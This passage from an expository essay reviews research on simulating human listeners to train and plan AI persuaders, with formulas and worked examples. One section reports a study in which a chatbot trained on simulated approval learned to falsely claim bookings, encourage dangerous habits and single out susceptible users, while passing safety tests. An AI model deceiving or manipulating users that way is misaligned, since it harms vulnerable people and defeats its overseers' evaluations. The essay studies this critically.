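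A sceptic could borrow Yudkowsky's argument that predicting a person is harder than being that person. If so, a perfect simulator would have to contain more than the content form claims. But a practice partner need not be a perfect predictor. It has to produce replies in the right proportions, and it makes no difference to the learner whether any particular woman would have given that reply. A program can add a correct line to a list of products and their prime factors by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. Similarly, a simulator can first specify that its simulated listener's brother fainted, and then answer as such a listener would.

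General ability is a poor guide to how well current models imitate people. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, put together ten tests related to simulating people. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 0.663 on them. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, averaged 0.533 before training on these kinds of tasks and 0.726 afterward. On one test, which involved reproducing school pupils' mistaken reasoning in mathematics, GPT-5.4 scored 0.57 and the far weaker GPT-5-nano scored 0.58. One possible reason is that commercial models, after learning to predict text, get further training that rewards helpful and correct answers, a stage that Yudkowsky's argument does not cover.

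### Three kinds of simulated listener

The easiest method is role-playing, in which the builder of a simulator gives a general language model a description of a person and a situation and has it answer as that person. In *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) made simulated players for a game by giving language models much the same instructions that human players had received. They added one sentence before the instructions, such as "Behave like a pessimistic person." They used eight of these personas and found that a mixture of them gave a more useful set of players than the same number without personas.

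Building a role-playing simulator requires no records of conversations, but the model may follow its assigned role too closely. In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write profiles of how real users think, based on their conversations, and then had simulators play those users. A second model judged how well each conversation fitted its profile. The role-playing simulators fitted the profiles more closely than the real users did, scoring 0.90 compared with 0.72.

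A fine-tuned simulator is a language model trained further on real conversations. The procedure is the same as before, except that only the person's side counts towards the penalty, so the model learns to write what the person wrote and uses the other side as context. Fine-tuning can work with little data. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B predicted 74.7% of human choices in a game used by Shapira and colleagues. After they trained it on the choices of 110 people, it predicted 79.6% of the choices of people who were not in the training data.

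Sun and colleagues add criticism to this kind of training. The simulator writes a draft, and a second language model, the judge, scores it and explains what is wrong with it. The simulator then writes another version using the comments. Training makes the better-scoring versions more likely, until the simulator no longer needs the comments. This improved results in most of their tests, but it brings back some of the builder's problem. The simulator learns to write what the judge rates as human, so if the judge is wrong about how people react to flattery, the simulator will learn the same mistake.

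The remaining method gives the simulator an explicit belief state, a running note of what the listener feels and intends, which it updates before each reply and then puts into words. Tennenholtz and colleagues built one that records the user's emotional state, mental load and intention. With h for the conversation so far, z for the note and u for the user's reply, it learns

p(z, u | h) = p(z | h) × p(u | h, z)

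To produce training data, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a note for each turn of real conversations, using only what came before the other side's next message.

Suppose a caller has just explained that giving blood takes half an hour. The note might read "wants to help, still afraid of needles, beginning to feel pressed", and the reply might be "Let me check my diary." The reply sounds more like progress than the note does, so a builder who scores the learner from the note can avoid rewarding it for polite evasions. Tennenholtz and colleagues also sketch, but do not test, a version in which a fixed profile governs how the state changes, for example how fast repetition annoys the listener. All such states have a weakness, which is that nobody has observed them. The notes are one model's guesses about what people were thinking, so they can be wrong in ways that the transcripts will not show.

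### One author who knows both sides

A role-playing model can also write every character's lines in a conversation. Many developers have produced training data this way. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, compared this method with two others, using GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. In one, two copies of a model each played a character and saw only that character's goals and background. In the other, each copy could also see the other's. The scenes included buyers and sellers haggling over second-hand goods and two strangers at a party trying to find out whether they had a friend in common.

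With GPT-3.5, 94% of the single author's haggling scenes ended in a sale, compared with 30% for the separate copies. At the party, the single author could see both lists of friends, and its characters named the common friend 13% of the way through the conversation on average, compared with 39% for the separate copies. Knowledge of both sides explains the party result well, since copies that could see each other's information did about as well as the single author. It does not fully explain the haggling result, because such copies still did much worse. A single author apparently also tends to write a buyer and a seller who want to agree.

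These habits carried over in training. After Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on about 1,250 single-author conversations, separate copies closed a sale in 93% of the haggling scenes. They barely improved at finding the common friend, because they had learned to guess names early without seeing the other person's list. A learner that practised on such simulated people could conclude that buyers give in and that first guesses are usually right.

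The study has no human figure to compare with the 94% and the 30%, so it does not establish that the separate copies haggled realistically. Human judges found the single author's conversations more natural, which is a reason to distrust first impressions. A builder can avoid the problem by running the learner and the listener as separate programs and hiding each one's notes from the other. The problem is harder to remove from the underlying model, because a language model learns about conversation partly from novels, film scripts and the dialogues in sales manuals, whose authors also knew both sides and had decided how the scene would end.

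### What people said and what they would have said

Even an accurate record of real conversations can mislead a learner, and this is the strongest point in the data form of the objection. Most text is observational, meaning it records how people replied to the messages they happened to get. A learner needs interventional data, which would record how people reply to messages chosen without regard to who receives them.

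Suppose an experienced caller gives past blood donors a brief reminder and newcomers a longer explanation, but occasionally mixes them up. After 200 calls, her results look like this.

| Message | Past donors who agreed | Newcomers who agreed | All who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 63 of 90 (70%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 64 of 100 |
| Explanation | 8 of 10 (80%) | 27 of 90 (30%) | 35 of 100 |

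The explanation works better than the reminder, both with past donors and with people who have never given blood. But the caller used the reminder with people who were easier to persuade. If the transcripts don't include who has given blood before, a simulator trained on them will predict agreement 64% of the time after a reminder and 35% after an explanation. A learner trained in that simulator will therefore use the reminder. If half the people it calls are past donors, it will persuade 40% of them all, while the explanation would have persuaded 55%.

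Statisticians write p(r | m) for the chance of reply r among people who received message m, and p(r | do(m)) for the chance of r if somebody sent m to everyone. Practice requires the second, but the records give only the first. Even a million calls by this caller would only make the misleading 64% more precise. The false link between friendly chat and help in Diplomacy is a related error.

The error disappears if the record contains everything the caller used to choose the message. The percentages within each column of the table are correct, so a simulator with data on who had given blood before would make the right comparison. Tennenholtz and colleagues assume roughly this when they treat a user's next words as depending only on the conversation so far. The assumption is reasonable for a chatbot's customers, because the chatbot's messages were based on the same text that the simulator receives.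 It is also fairly safe for strangers arguing on the internet, but much less safe for a car salesman who has seen the car the customer arrived in, or a colleague who has learned over ten years when to ask for a favour.

Dubois estimates that there are only about 10<sup>9</sup> records pairing an action with its result, against 10<sup>13</sup> tokens of text. He has robots, driving simulators and games in mind, and such records are more plentiful for conversation. A message and its reply are both text, so every archived argument pairs an action with its result. But the archives often give no reason to believe that somebody else could have sent the same message and got the same reply. Zhu also warns that ordinary language training does not guarantee reliable predictions when an action is unfamiliar or an interaction is long.

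### When the learner stops talking like the recorded speakers

Practice makes the problem worse because it is meant to change how the learner talks. Tennenholtz and colleagues examine a common way of building simulators that has this problem. Developers collect conversations, have a language model label each one by how it went, such as "frustrated user" or "user bought the item", and train a simulator to produce the user's side given the label. To simulate a frustrated user later, they supply that label. But the label describes how the conversation ended, which depended partly on what the program talking to the user did.

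They give an example with two products. When a program recommends a product, 80% of customers buy it if it is product 1 and 20% if it is product 0. The program that collected the data recommended each product half the time, so half of its conversations were labelled "bought". The simulator starts each conversation by assigning the label "bought" with a probability of 1/2, and then makes the customer act accordingly. A new program that always recommends product 1 should sell to 80% of customers, but in the simulator it sells to 50%, the same as a program that always recommends product 0. A learner therefore can't find out from the simulator that product 1 sells better.

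The error can also grow with the length of a conversation. At each turn, one can divide the true probability of the user's words by the probability the simulator gives them, and multiply these ratios together. The product would always be 1 in a correct simulator. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that if each ratio has a variance of at least η, the variance of the product after T turns is at least

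(1 + η)<sup>T</sup> − 1

With η = 0.1, that is 1.6 after ten turns and 5.7 after twenty. The proof concerns simulators whose labels depend on what the other side did, and these have the fault however well they write. Labels that describe the user before the conversation, such as age or the original request, do not cause it.

To test the remedies, they trained simulators on people's conversations with nine assistants for shoe shopping, then had the simulators talk to four unfamiliar assistants. One of these was extremely terse. Real people wrote 11.7 words a turn to it, and the label-driven simulator wrote 25.4. A simulator with a belief state wrote 14.1, and one that also received the assistant's instructions wrote 11.8. The last figure nearly matches the human one, but a learner in training would get only part of that benefit, because reinforcement learning changes a policy by adjusting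 its internal numbers, and no written instruction describes the result. The figure for the belief state alone is therefore a better guide to what a builder could expect. The test also measured how people wrote and what they asked for, but not whether a new argument would change their minds.

### Predicting real choices from simulated ones

Shapira and colleagues tested simulated people in a game closer to persuasion. A travel agent has seven reviews of a hotel and shows one to a traveller, who decides whether to go. The agent, a simple program, gains whenever the traveller goes, while the traveller gains by going to good hotels and avoiding bad ones. They play ten rounds, so the traveller can learn whether to trust the agent. The study used six agents, each with a different fixed strategy, ranging from always showing the best review to honestly matching the review to the hotel.

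The researchers trained a small prediction program on the choices of up to 110 people and tested it on the choices of another 100. They then trained the same program only on the choices of language models role-playing as travellers. With 512 or more travellers played by Qwen-2-72B, the program predicted real people's choices better than it did after training on 110 real people. With 4,096, its accuracy reached 79.1%. None of the other four language models they tried produced data as good as that from the 110 people. A cruder method, based on the tone of the review and not the agent's past behaviour, reached between 76% and 77%. The simulated travellers' advantage over this method was small, and the researchers attribute it to the travellers remembering, as people do, whether the agent had misled them.

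The best results came from using the real choices to improve the simulator. Shapira and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the 110 people's choices and had it generate new travellers. The program trained on these simulated travellers reached 80.1%, compared with about 78% when trained directly on the 110 people's choices. This goes against the data form of the objection, since the same real data improved predictions more when used to train a simulator. But the fine-tuned model reached 79.6% when it predicted the choices itself, so most of the gain seems to have come from what it had already learned from text, and little from the extra simulated travellers.

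This experiment tested prediction, and the agents in the test used the same strategies as the agents in training. A persuader that had invented a new strategy would have been a harder test. High accuracy may also not help much in choosing a message. In the earlier example, three messages won agreement from 38%, 42% and 40% of listeners. A predictor that always answered "no" would be right about 60% of the time for each message, so its predictions would not help the caller choose between them. Ranking messages requires accurate probabilities, and the programs trained only on simulated travellers predicted these less well than those trained on people. Adding the 110 people's choices to the travellers from the fine-tuned model cut the average error in the probabilities from 0.15 to 0.08, without changing the accuracy.

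### What people leave unwritten

Pretraining, the long first stage of learning from general text, supplies much of what a builder would otherwise have to write by hand. This includes ordinary excuses and objections, the reasons people give for changing their minds, and conventions of language that programs would never develop by talking to copies of themselves. This material comes from records that nobody made to teach persuasion. As a result, the builder form of the objection loses most of its force. The data form loses some, because a model already trained on text about millions of other people can learn much more from 110 people's choices.

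But people write most when they have something to say, so text underrepresents those who don't respond. Suppose a blood service sends a request to 1,000 people, 40 of them answer, and 30 of those agree. Then 75% of the written replies are a yes, but only 3% of the people who got the request agreed. The other 960 leave no text for a model to learn from. Private conversations, such as asking for a raise, are also rarely written down, and text seldom records whether somebody who agreed to come turned up. A blood service could fill some of these gaps from its own records of everyone it wrote to and everyone who came, but only for the messages it has already sent.

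## Planning and practising inside imagined conversations

A blood service's records cover only the messages it has already sent, but a language model will produce a reply to any message. A program can therefore try a message on the model before sending it to a person. It can also hold thousands of conversations with the model in advance and learn from how they went. Both are forms of planning in imagination, which means choosing or learning actions by trying them on a world model rather than in the world. Neither needs a person to answer, so together they are the main reply to the circularity objection.

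### Looking ahead before each message

In *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, Yu, Chen and Yu (2023) built GDP-Zero, an early program of this kind that tries to persuade people to donate to the charity Save the Children. They had access to 300 human conversations on the same task but doubted that these were good training data, because persuaders use different strategies and nobody knows which were best. The programs they used to predict a persuader's next type of move were right at most 25% of the time.

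GDP-Zero gives four jobs to ChatGPT, without training it any further. ChatGPT suggests types of move, writes the persuader's words, writes the listener's reply and estimates how willing the listener now is to donate. For the estimate, the program adds a request for a donation to the end of the imagined conversation and has ChatGPT answer several times as the listener. The search repeats all this many times. For each type of move a, it records the average estimate Q(a) and the number of tries N(a). It next explores the move with the highest value of

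Q(a) + c × √(total tries) / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) favours moves that have gone well so far, and the fraction favours moves the search has hardly tried. The constant c sets the balance between them. When the search ends, the program picks the type of move it has explored most and sends the wording that had the best estimate.

No program can average over every possible reply, but a plan based on a single imagined reply could go badly wrong if that reply was unlikely. GDP-Zero therefore plans in types of move and uses several wordings of each. Of the components Yu and colleagues tested separately, this one did the most to make the messages persuasive.

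The researchers first had ChatGPT compare messages written with and without planning, at 154 points in 20 of the human conversations. ChatGPT preferred the planned message 51% of the time when planning used 5 imagined paths per message, and 59% of the time when it used 50. This is weak evidence, because the same model had written the messages, played the listener and judged the result. The researchers acknowledged that ChatGPT might favour its own work and might not judge persuasiveness reliably.

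They then had crowdworkers talk to the programs and fill in a survey, collecting 40 responses for GDP-Zero, 35 for ChatGPT without planning and 36 for a program whose fixed strategy came from expert knowledge. The crowdworkers rated GDP-Zero 4.38 out of 5 for being convincing, compared with 4.10 for plain ChatGPT and 4.11 for the expert strategy. They also rated it less manipulative, at 2.29 compared with 2.96 and 2.64. Their reported probability of donating was 0.79 with GDP-Zero, 0.73 with plain ChatGPT and 0.72 with the expert strategy. But the 0.06 difference from plain ChatGPT is smaller than its standard error of about 0.09. The study therefore supports the claim that planning made ChatGPT seem more convincing, but doesn't show whether it would raise more money.

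Even so, this is a useful test of the content form of the objection. ChatGPT wrote the words both with and without planning, so the higher ratings came from searching through its own predictions, not from a better persuader. The improvement was modest and the search was slow. It took 18 seconds with 5 imagined paths and 740 seconds with 50, which is longer than most listeners would wait for the next message.

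A newer program saves time by deciding how far ahead to look. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine-then-Plan*, let it imagine anything from no steps at all up to a fixed maximum. Looking too few steps ahead misses delayed consequences, but every extra step costs computing time and gives the world model's errors another chance to grow. One version of the program learns the trade-off by trial and error. After each action it receives

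reward = r − λ × K − μ

where r is the reward from the task, K is the number of steps it imagined, λ is the price of each imagined step and μ is a fixed charge for every action.

The researchers tested the method on simulated household chores, science experiments, online shopping and the use of software tools. On the chores, a version that didn't require training the agent succeeded 36% of the time with the model Qwen2.5-7B. The same model succeeded 17% of the time when it reasoned without imagining consequences, and 28% when it used a tree search and served as its own world model. The advantage was smaller when the agents were trained. The version that learned how far ahead to look reached 85%, and the best trained rival in the main comparison reached 83%.

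None of these tasks involves changing anyone's mind, and part of the method would be hard to apply to persuasion. The world model learned from expert demonstrations and the agent's own attempts, so that it could predict the results of actions that no expert would take. An agent can make any number of mistakes with a simulated cupboard, but the equivalent data for persuasion would be a record of clumsy attempts on real people, which is the experience that simulated practice is meant to replace.

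### Learning from conversations that nobody held

A search of this kind starts again with every message. A conversational program can avoid much of this work by simulating conversations in advance and learning from the results, as AlphaZero learned from its searches. *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) applies this approach to two tasks, teaching and giving travel advice.

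The researchers began by having GPT-3.5 describe different people who might come to the program, such as an indecisive traveller or one with a small budget. GPT-3.5 then wrote whole conversations, following instructions about who the person was and whether the program would succeed. The people in these conversations often announced their preferences before anyone had asked, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 revise the conversations according to written criteria. The person had to gradually reveal what mattered to them, and their mood at the end had to fit the outcome.

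The learner was GPT-2, an older and far smaller model. It learned by offline reinforcement learning, which works from a fixed set of conversations and tries out nothing new. The algorithm estimates Q(s, a), the expected result of writing a in situation s, and V(s), the value of the situation itself. It then adjusts the language model's probabilities:

new probability of a ∝ old probability of a × e<sup>β(Q(s, a) − V(s))</sup>

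Words become more likely when they lead to better results than expected in that situation, and β sets how strongly. This can produce a conversation better than any in the data. For example, one imagined travel agent might ask an excellent opening question and then recommend a hotel the customer can't afford, while another asks nothing useful but responds well to a complaint about price. A program that copied either conversation would copy its faults too, but one that learns the value of each step can combine the first agent's opening with the second agent's response to the complaint. With a fixed set of conversations, however, the algorithm may overrate messages that never fail in the data. Offline methods counter this by making their estimates deliberately pessimistic.

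Twelve people talked to the trained GPT-2 and to GPT-3.5, which had instructions to find out about the person before giving advice. They didn't know which program was which. Their average ratings, out of 5, were as follows.

| Rating | Teaching, GPT-3.5 | Teaching, trained GPT-2 | Travel, GPT-3.5 | Travel, trained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the task well | 3.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Sounded natural | 2.3 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
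| Asked useful questions | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Overall satisfaction | 2.4 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

According to the content form of the objection, a learner should not become better than the model that supplied its practice. Yet real people rated GPT-2 above GPT-3.5, which had written every conversation GPT-2 learned from. But there were only twelve judges, and they rated how the conversations went, not how much they had learned or whether they enjoyed the holiday. GPT-2 may also have been rated higher partly because its messages were shorter. GPT-3.5 tended to send long questionnaires, and in a separate test with 50 simulated travellers it used 118 tokens per message, compared with GPT-2's 43. In that test, GPT-2's first recommendation was right 44% of the time and GPT-3.5's 18%, but by the end of the conversation GPT-2 had found the right activity in 86% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 82%. The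 simulated travellers made the right activity easy to find by saying plainly what they liked.

Hong and colleagues also tested whether the reinforcement learning was necessary. They trained one copy of GPT-2 to imitate all the imagined conversations and another to imitate only the successful ones. The researchers then played difficult users, such as a pupil who overestimates what he knows, and had the twelve people rate the transcripts. On task performance in teaching, the reinforcement learner scored 3.9, while the imitators scored 2.4 and 2.1. In travel it scored 3.8 and they scored 1.4 and 1.6, though the three models' questions were rated about equally useful there. The difference is probably smaller in ordinary conversations, because the researchers chose situations that the imagined conversations covered poorly and where they expected imitation to fail.

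The way GPT-3.5 wrote the data is a more serious weakness. It wrote both sides, which tends to produce characters who agree too easily, as Zhou and colleagues found with haggling. It was also given the outcome before it wrote the conversation. A model told to write a successful sale can invent an easy customer, and the learner may then associate the success with whatever the agent happened to say. Tennenholtz and colleagues found the same fault in simulators that receive a label for how the conversation ends. The revision step reduces this fault somewhat, but its criteria came from researchers who already knew that a good adviser asks before recommending, so part of the lesson came from them.

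### Practising on listeners that answer

A fixed collection has no reply to a message that its author did not think of. In later work, a language model takes the listener's place, so every new message from the learner gets an answer. Three studies from 2026 train persuaders this way.

Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, used Qwen2.5-7B as the listener. Their persuader, with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), was less than half its size. The two argued about controversial claims from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and the listener started out against the claim. After each of its turns, the researchers had the listener rate its agreement with the claim and with the opposite claim, and they combined the answers into a score S between 0 and 1. If the score changed from S to S′, the persuader's main reward was

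(S′ − S) / (1 − S) for a rise, and (S′ − S) / S for a fall.

A rise from 0.4 to 0.55 earns 0.25, while an equal rise from 0.8 to 0.95 earns 0.75, because the last doubts are the hardest to remove.

Before each turn, the persuader also lists three likely objections, and a small separate program estimates how firmly the listener holds each one. The table shows how many percentage points the listeners moved towards the claim over a conversation, averaged over three collections of topics. All three persuaders started from the same model, and only Qwen2.5-7B was used in the training.

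| Persuader | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Trained without the help | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| Trained with the help (ToMAP) | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |

Practice more than doubled ToMAP's effect on both Qwen and Llama, but made almost no difference with Phi-4. The persuader that had practised without help did worse with Phi-4 than it had before practising. A second persuader, which started from a different model, improved with all three listeners, so the failure isn't inevitable. But the drop with Phi-4 shows that practice on one simulated listener can damage performance with another, even though both are language models.

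ToMAP tested persuasion on a simulated listener, not on real people. Human experts read 100 of the conversations and guessed the listener's final opinion from what it had written. Their guesses matched the listener's own rating 78% of the time. This suggests that the listener's ratings fit what it wrote, but it is not evidence that a person would have reacted to the arguments the same way.

The reward is also limited to the change after a single exchange, so the persuader has no reason to prepare for a later one. A question like the blood-donation caller's, which persuades nobody by itself, would receive no reward unless the listener happened to respond well to being asked.

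Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, looked at how varied the listeners need to be. They turned historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into a game in which a prosecutor presents evidence to a court over three rounds. GPT-5-mini played the court, with instructions to change its mind according to a mathematical rule. One such rule, for two possible verdicts, is

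odds of guilt afterwards = (strength of evidence)<sup>β</sup> × (odds of guilt before)<sup>α</sup>

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent. With α = β = 1, the court follows Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to update a belief. Suppose the court thinks guilt and innocence equally likely and hears testimony of strength 4. Under Bayes' rule, it moves to odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% probability of guilt. With β = 0.5 it underreacts and reaches 67%, and with β = 2 it overreacts and reaches 94%. Other courts in the mixture held on to their earlier opinion, or gave more weight to evidence that formed a coherent story.

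The prosecutor's reward was the rise in the court's belief in guilt, whether or not the defendant was guilty. The belief started at 50%, so it could rise by at most 50 points. The researchers trained each of three small models in two ways, once on courts that followed Bayes' rule and once on a mixture of Bayesian and other courts, then tested every version on a mixture. The average rise was 45.5 points after mixed training and 40.6 after Bayesian training for Llama-3.1-8B, 44.3 and 39.7 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 45.6 and 44.5 for Mistral-7B. Llama and Qwen also did better on the Bayesian courts after mixed training, even though that training included fewer of them.

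The researchers then tried to make the courts more realistic by fitting α and β to the verdicts from 446 court sessions. With these courts, mixed practice raised Llama's average from 25.7 to 44.0 points and Qwen's from 20.4 to 34.4, but Mistral's fell from 41.9 to 39.0. Variety usually helped, as it had with the simulated cooks. But the courts in the mixture differed only in how they weighed evidence, and GPT-5-mini ran every version used in training. The only human participants were 35 crowdworkers who checked the labels for the strength of the evidence, so the researchers did not measure whether either kind of practice made a prosecutor better at persuading people.

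In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (October 2026), Liu, Shen and colleagues tried to reward a persuader both for winning and for the steps that led there. Qwen3-14B plays the listener, who has a hidden profile and may resist because they are certain of their view, see it as part of their identity, dislike pressure or feel torn. The researchers drew on psychological theories to write rules for how the listener reacts. Under these rules, pressure increases resistance, trust is easier to lose than to gain, and an approach used more than twice without progress stops working permanently.

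At the end of a conversation, the persuader earns 3 points if the listener accepts, 1 if it accepts subject to some final check, −1 if it has not decided and −3 if it refuses. A second model adds or subtracts up to 2 points for the quality of the strategy. This alone teaches slowly. The algorithm compares four conversations about the same case, and if all four end in the same way, it has nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore added a reward for each turn. After every reply, the program makes a temporary copy of the conversation and puts three yes-or-no questions to the listener: whether the persuader understands its worry, whether the persuader is convincing and whether it feels more open than before. The listener's belief B is the average, over the three questions, of its probability of answering yes minus its probability of answering no. The reward for turn t is

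(B<sub>t</sub> − B<sub>t−1</sub>) / 2

The program then deletes the copy, so the questions put to it do not affect the conversation. Training also credits each message with changes in belief on later turns, so a message that asks a question can receive credit for the argument it makes possible.

In 120 new cases, the listener fully accepted 52.5% of the time. Without the rewards for each turn, the best result was 35.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of five language models given instructions but no training, reached 25.8%. Doubling the weight on the reward for changes in belief cut full acceptance to 30.0%. Removing the reward for the outcome cut it to 19.2%, because the persuader learned to make the listener receptive without getting a decision. With only 120 cases, each percentage is uncertain by up to nine points, and the researchers trained only one persuader for each weight.

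The trained persuader asked an open question about the listener's concerns in about 80% of its first messages. As the conversation went on, it asked fewer of these questions and turned to practical details and requests for a decision. Nobody had told it to follow this order, which closely resembles the caller's policy of asking first. But the researchers had hidden and varied the listener's reasons for resisting, and had rewarded the persuader when the listener felt understood. The builder form of the objection therefore still has some force here, because the persuader discovered a good way to handle listeners who resist in the ways their builders thought people do.

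The result also depended on which model played the listener. In a smaller test, the full acceptance rate was 52% with the training listener, 75% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The persuader still beat the untrained models with all three listeners, so it had learned more than the quirks of one listener. Liu, Shen and colleagues leave open whether the skill would carry over to people, and they do not claim that their listeners simulate humans faithfully.

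### Learning which users to manipulate

These persuaders had instructions to change someone's mind, but a program can also learn to influence people when it is trained only to please them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by two language models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the chatbot, then trained it to imitate the best-rated ones and avoid the worst-rated ones.

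The simulated users talked about personal problems, asked for help with a booking, wanted advice on a risky choice or raised political questions. In all four settings, the chatbot learned harmful ways to win approval. When the booking system failed, it told users it had made the booking, which they could not immediately check. It encouraged some users in dangerous habits because those users rewarded encouragement.

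In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation. The chatbot learned to recognise them from the conversation and manipulated them, while still treating the others properly. If 98 users in 100 reward good advice and 2 reward bad advice, a chatbot that gives everyone good advice pleases 98 of them, while one that can tell the groups apart can please all 100. This small gain is enough to encourage manipulation because the chatbot loses no approval from the other 98. A policy chooses each message based on the conversation so far, so it can be harmless in most conversations and harmful in a few.

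This pattern also makes the behaviour hard to detect. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than before training, and sometimes better. Adding safety examples to the training improved scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm. Having another language model filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes the chatbot learned subtler manipulation instead.

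Williams and colleagues concede that their users' feedback is not realistic in every setting. They argue that it only has to be realistic for a small minority of users, because a chatbot can learn to manipulate just those users. This makes the result more worrying than an average over simulated users would suggest, but it doesn't establish that the chatbot could identify susceptible people in real conversations. It learned to recognise clues that language models had put into simulated conversations, and real people may give different clues or none. The experiment does show that a developer who trains on simulated approval may unintentionally produce a manipulative chatbot before it has talked to any real people.

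### What imagined practice can add

All these programs learn about people from models of people, and a theorem from information theory limits what they can gain. Let X be how people really respond, Y a language model and Z the conversations that the model imagines. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I(X; Y) measures how much information Y contains about X. The theorem, called the data-processing inequality, means that neither imagined conversations nor anything a learner works out from them can contain more information about people than the model that produced the conversations.

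For example, a model that learned only from the blood service's written replies would predict agreement 75% of the time when the true rate was 3%, and imagining more requests would not correct the error.

The theorem applies to the simulator and the learner combined. A learner may still gain a lot from a simulator that has more information, as GPT-2 did from GPT-3.5. New information can also come from other sources, such as the psychologists' theories behind the hidden profiles or the court records behind the values of α and β. In each case the information comes from somebody who has observed people, and more computing time can't replace that observation.

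But the inequality measures only information, not the work needed to use it, and that work matters in dealing with people as it does in chess. A model may be able to list the objections to a claim and estimate how much each one matters to the listener, yet still write a message that doesn't address them.

Han and colleagues gave their untrained persuader the list of objections and the estimates of the listener's attitude, but its effect did not improve (8.2 points, compared with 8.4 without them). After reinforcement learning, a persuader with the same kind of information achieved 19.2. The results with Phi-4 suggest that part of the gain came from getting to know one particular listener, so the experiment does not cleanly separate learning new facts from learning to use old ones. GDP-Zero separates the two better, because ChatGPT supplied both the persuader and the imagined listener. Planning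 gave the persuader no facts that ChatGPT lacked, but people found the result more convincing.

People rehearse conversations for the same reason. Kaj Sotala (2017), in *How feasible is the rapid development of artificial superintelligence?*, treats mental simulation as one of two major parts of human expertise, alongside pattern recognition. A man who has decided not to lend his brother any more money might imagine the conversation on the way to see him, and realise that his brother will bring up having once paid their mother's rent. The man has known about the rent for years, but without the rehearsal he might have thought of an answer only on the way home. But if his brother lost his job last week and nobody has told the man, rehearsing won't prepare him for that.

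A program can rehearse far more often than the man can, and with many more versions of the brother. It can also store the results, so that it can immediately give an answer it previously had to search for. But repetition also strengthens mistakes. If the program's model wrongly predicts that the brother gives way when somebody raises his voice, a thousand rehearsals will make acting on that prediction a habit, and the program will be better prepared for behaviour the real brother doesn't show.

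The information limit therefore supports the data form of the objection on one point, since facts about people that the model lacks can come only from people. But a learner with a simulator may still need fewer of those facts than a learner without one. How many it needs depends on how much the model has learned from text and how many of the model's errors affect which message the learner chooses.

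## How accurate the simulator has to be

The circularity objection assumes that only an accurate simulator can teach. Jiang (2025), in *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, comes close to the same view about reinforcement learning in general. Jiang distinguishes a "digital twin", a near-exact replica in which a learner can acquire its final policy, from a "vibe simulator", a rough imitation. Engineers use a vibe simulator to debug their training method, then discard the policies learned in it. Jiang adds that accurate simulators are not always feasible, especially where human psychology is involved. If these were the only two kinds of simulator, a simulator of people would have to be almost perfect to teach persuasion.

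### The worst an inaccurate simulator can do

The standard result on this question is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved for any environment with a finite number of states. Let N be the number of states, T the number of steps and G the highest possible total score. For the simulator to estimate a policy's score to within ε, it is enough that every probability and every payoff in it is within roughly

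(ε / (N × T × G))²

of the true value. In a conversation, the state is everything said so far, so N is about 10<sup>20</sup> for the ten-turn calls considered earlier. If T = 10, G = 1 and ε = 0.1, each probability has to be right to about 10<sup>−44</sup>, which nobody could ever check.

The requirement is so extreme because the lemma limits the error in each probability separately, and tiny errors in a vast number of them can add up. A version for conversation adds them up first. Let p(r) be the probability that a real listener gives reply r, and q(r) the probability that a simulated one does. The total variation distance between them is

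d(p, q) = ½ × Σ |p(r) − q(r)|

where the sum runs over all replies. If 40% of real listeners agree, 35% hesitate and 25% refuse, while the simulated shares are 45%, 30% and 25%, the distance is 0.05.

Now suppose that a conversation contains H replies and ends with a single score between 0 and 1, and that the distance is never more than e, whatever the two sides have said before. Then for any fixed policy π,

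|S(π) − R(π)| ≤ H × e

S(π) and R(π) are again the policy's average scores with simulated and real people. The argument compares the learner's conversation with a real listener to its conversation with a simulated one. Because the two listeners' reply probabilities overlap so much, their replies can be paired so that they match with probability at least 1 − e at each turn. As long as the replies match, the learner treats both listeners alike. The chance that the conversations diverge at any of the H replies is at most H × e, and the scores can then differ by at most 1, so S(π) and R(π) differ by at most H × e.

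With ten replies and e = 0.05, the estimate could be off by 0.5. The possible loss is twice that when the learner uses the simulator to choose between policies, because the simulator can score a good policy too low and a bad one too high. For example, a policy that persuades 95% of real people might score 0.45 in the simulator while one that persuades nobody scores 0.50, so the learner would pick the useless one. The bound on the loss is therefore 1, which guarantees nothing because no policy can lose more than that. To guarantee a loss of at most 5 percentage points, e would have to be 0.0025.

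Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the usual proof is too pessimistic. It adds a new error at every step, although a conversation that went off course at the second reply can't go off course again at the seventh. Counting each conversation only once changes the limit to

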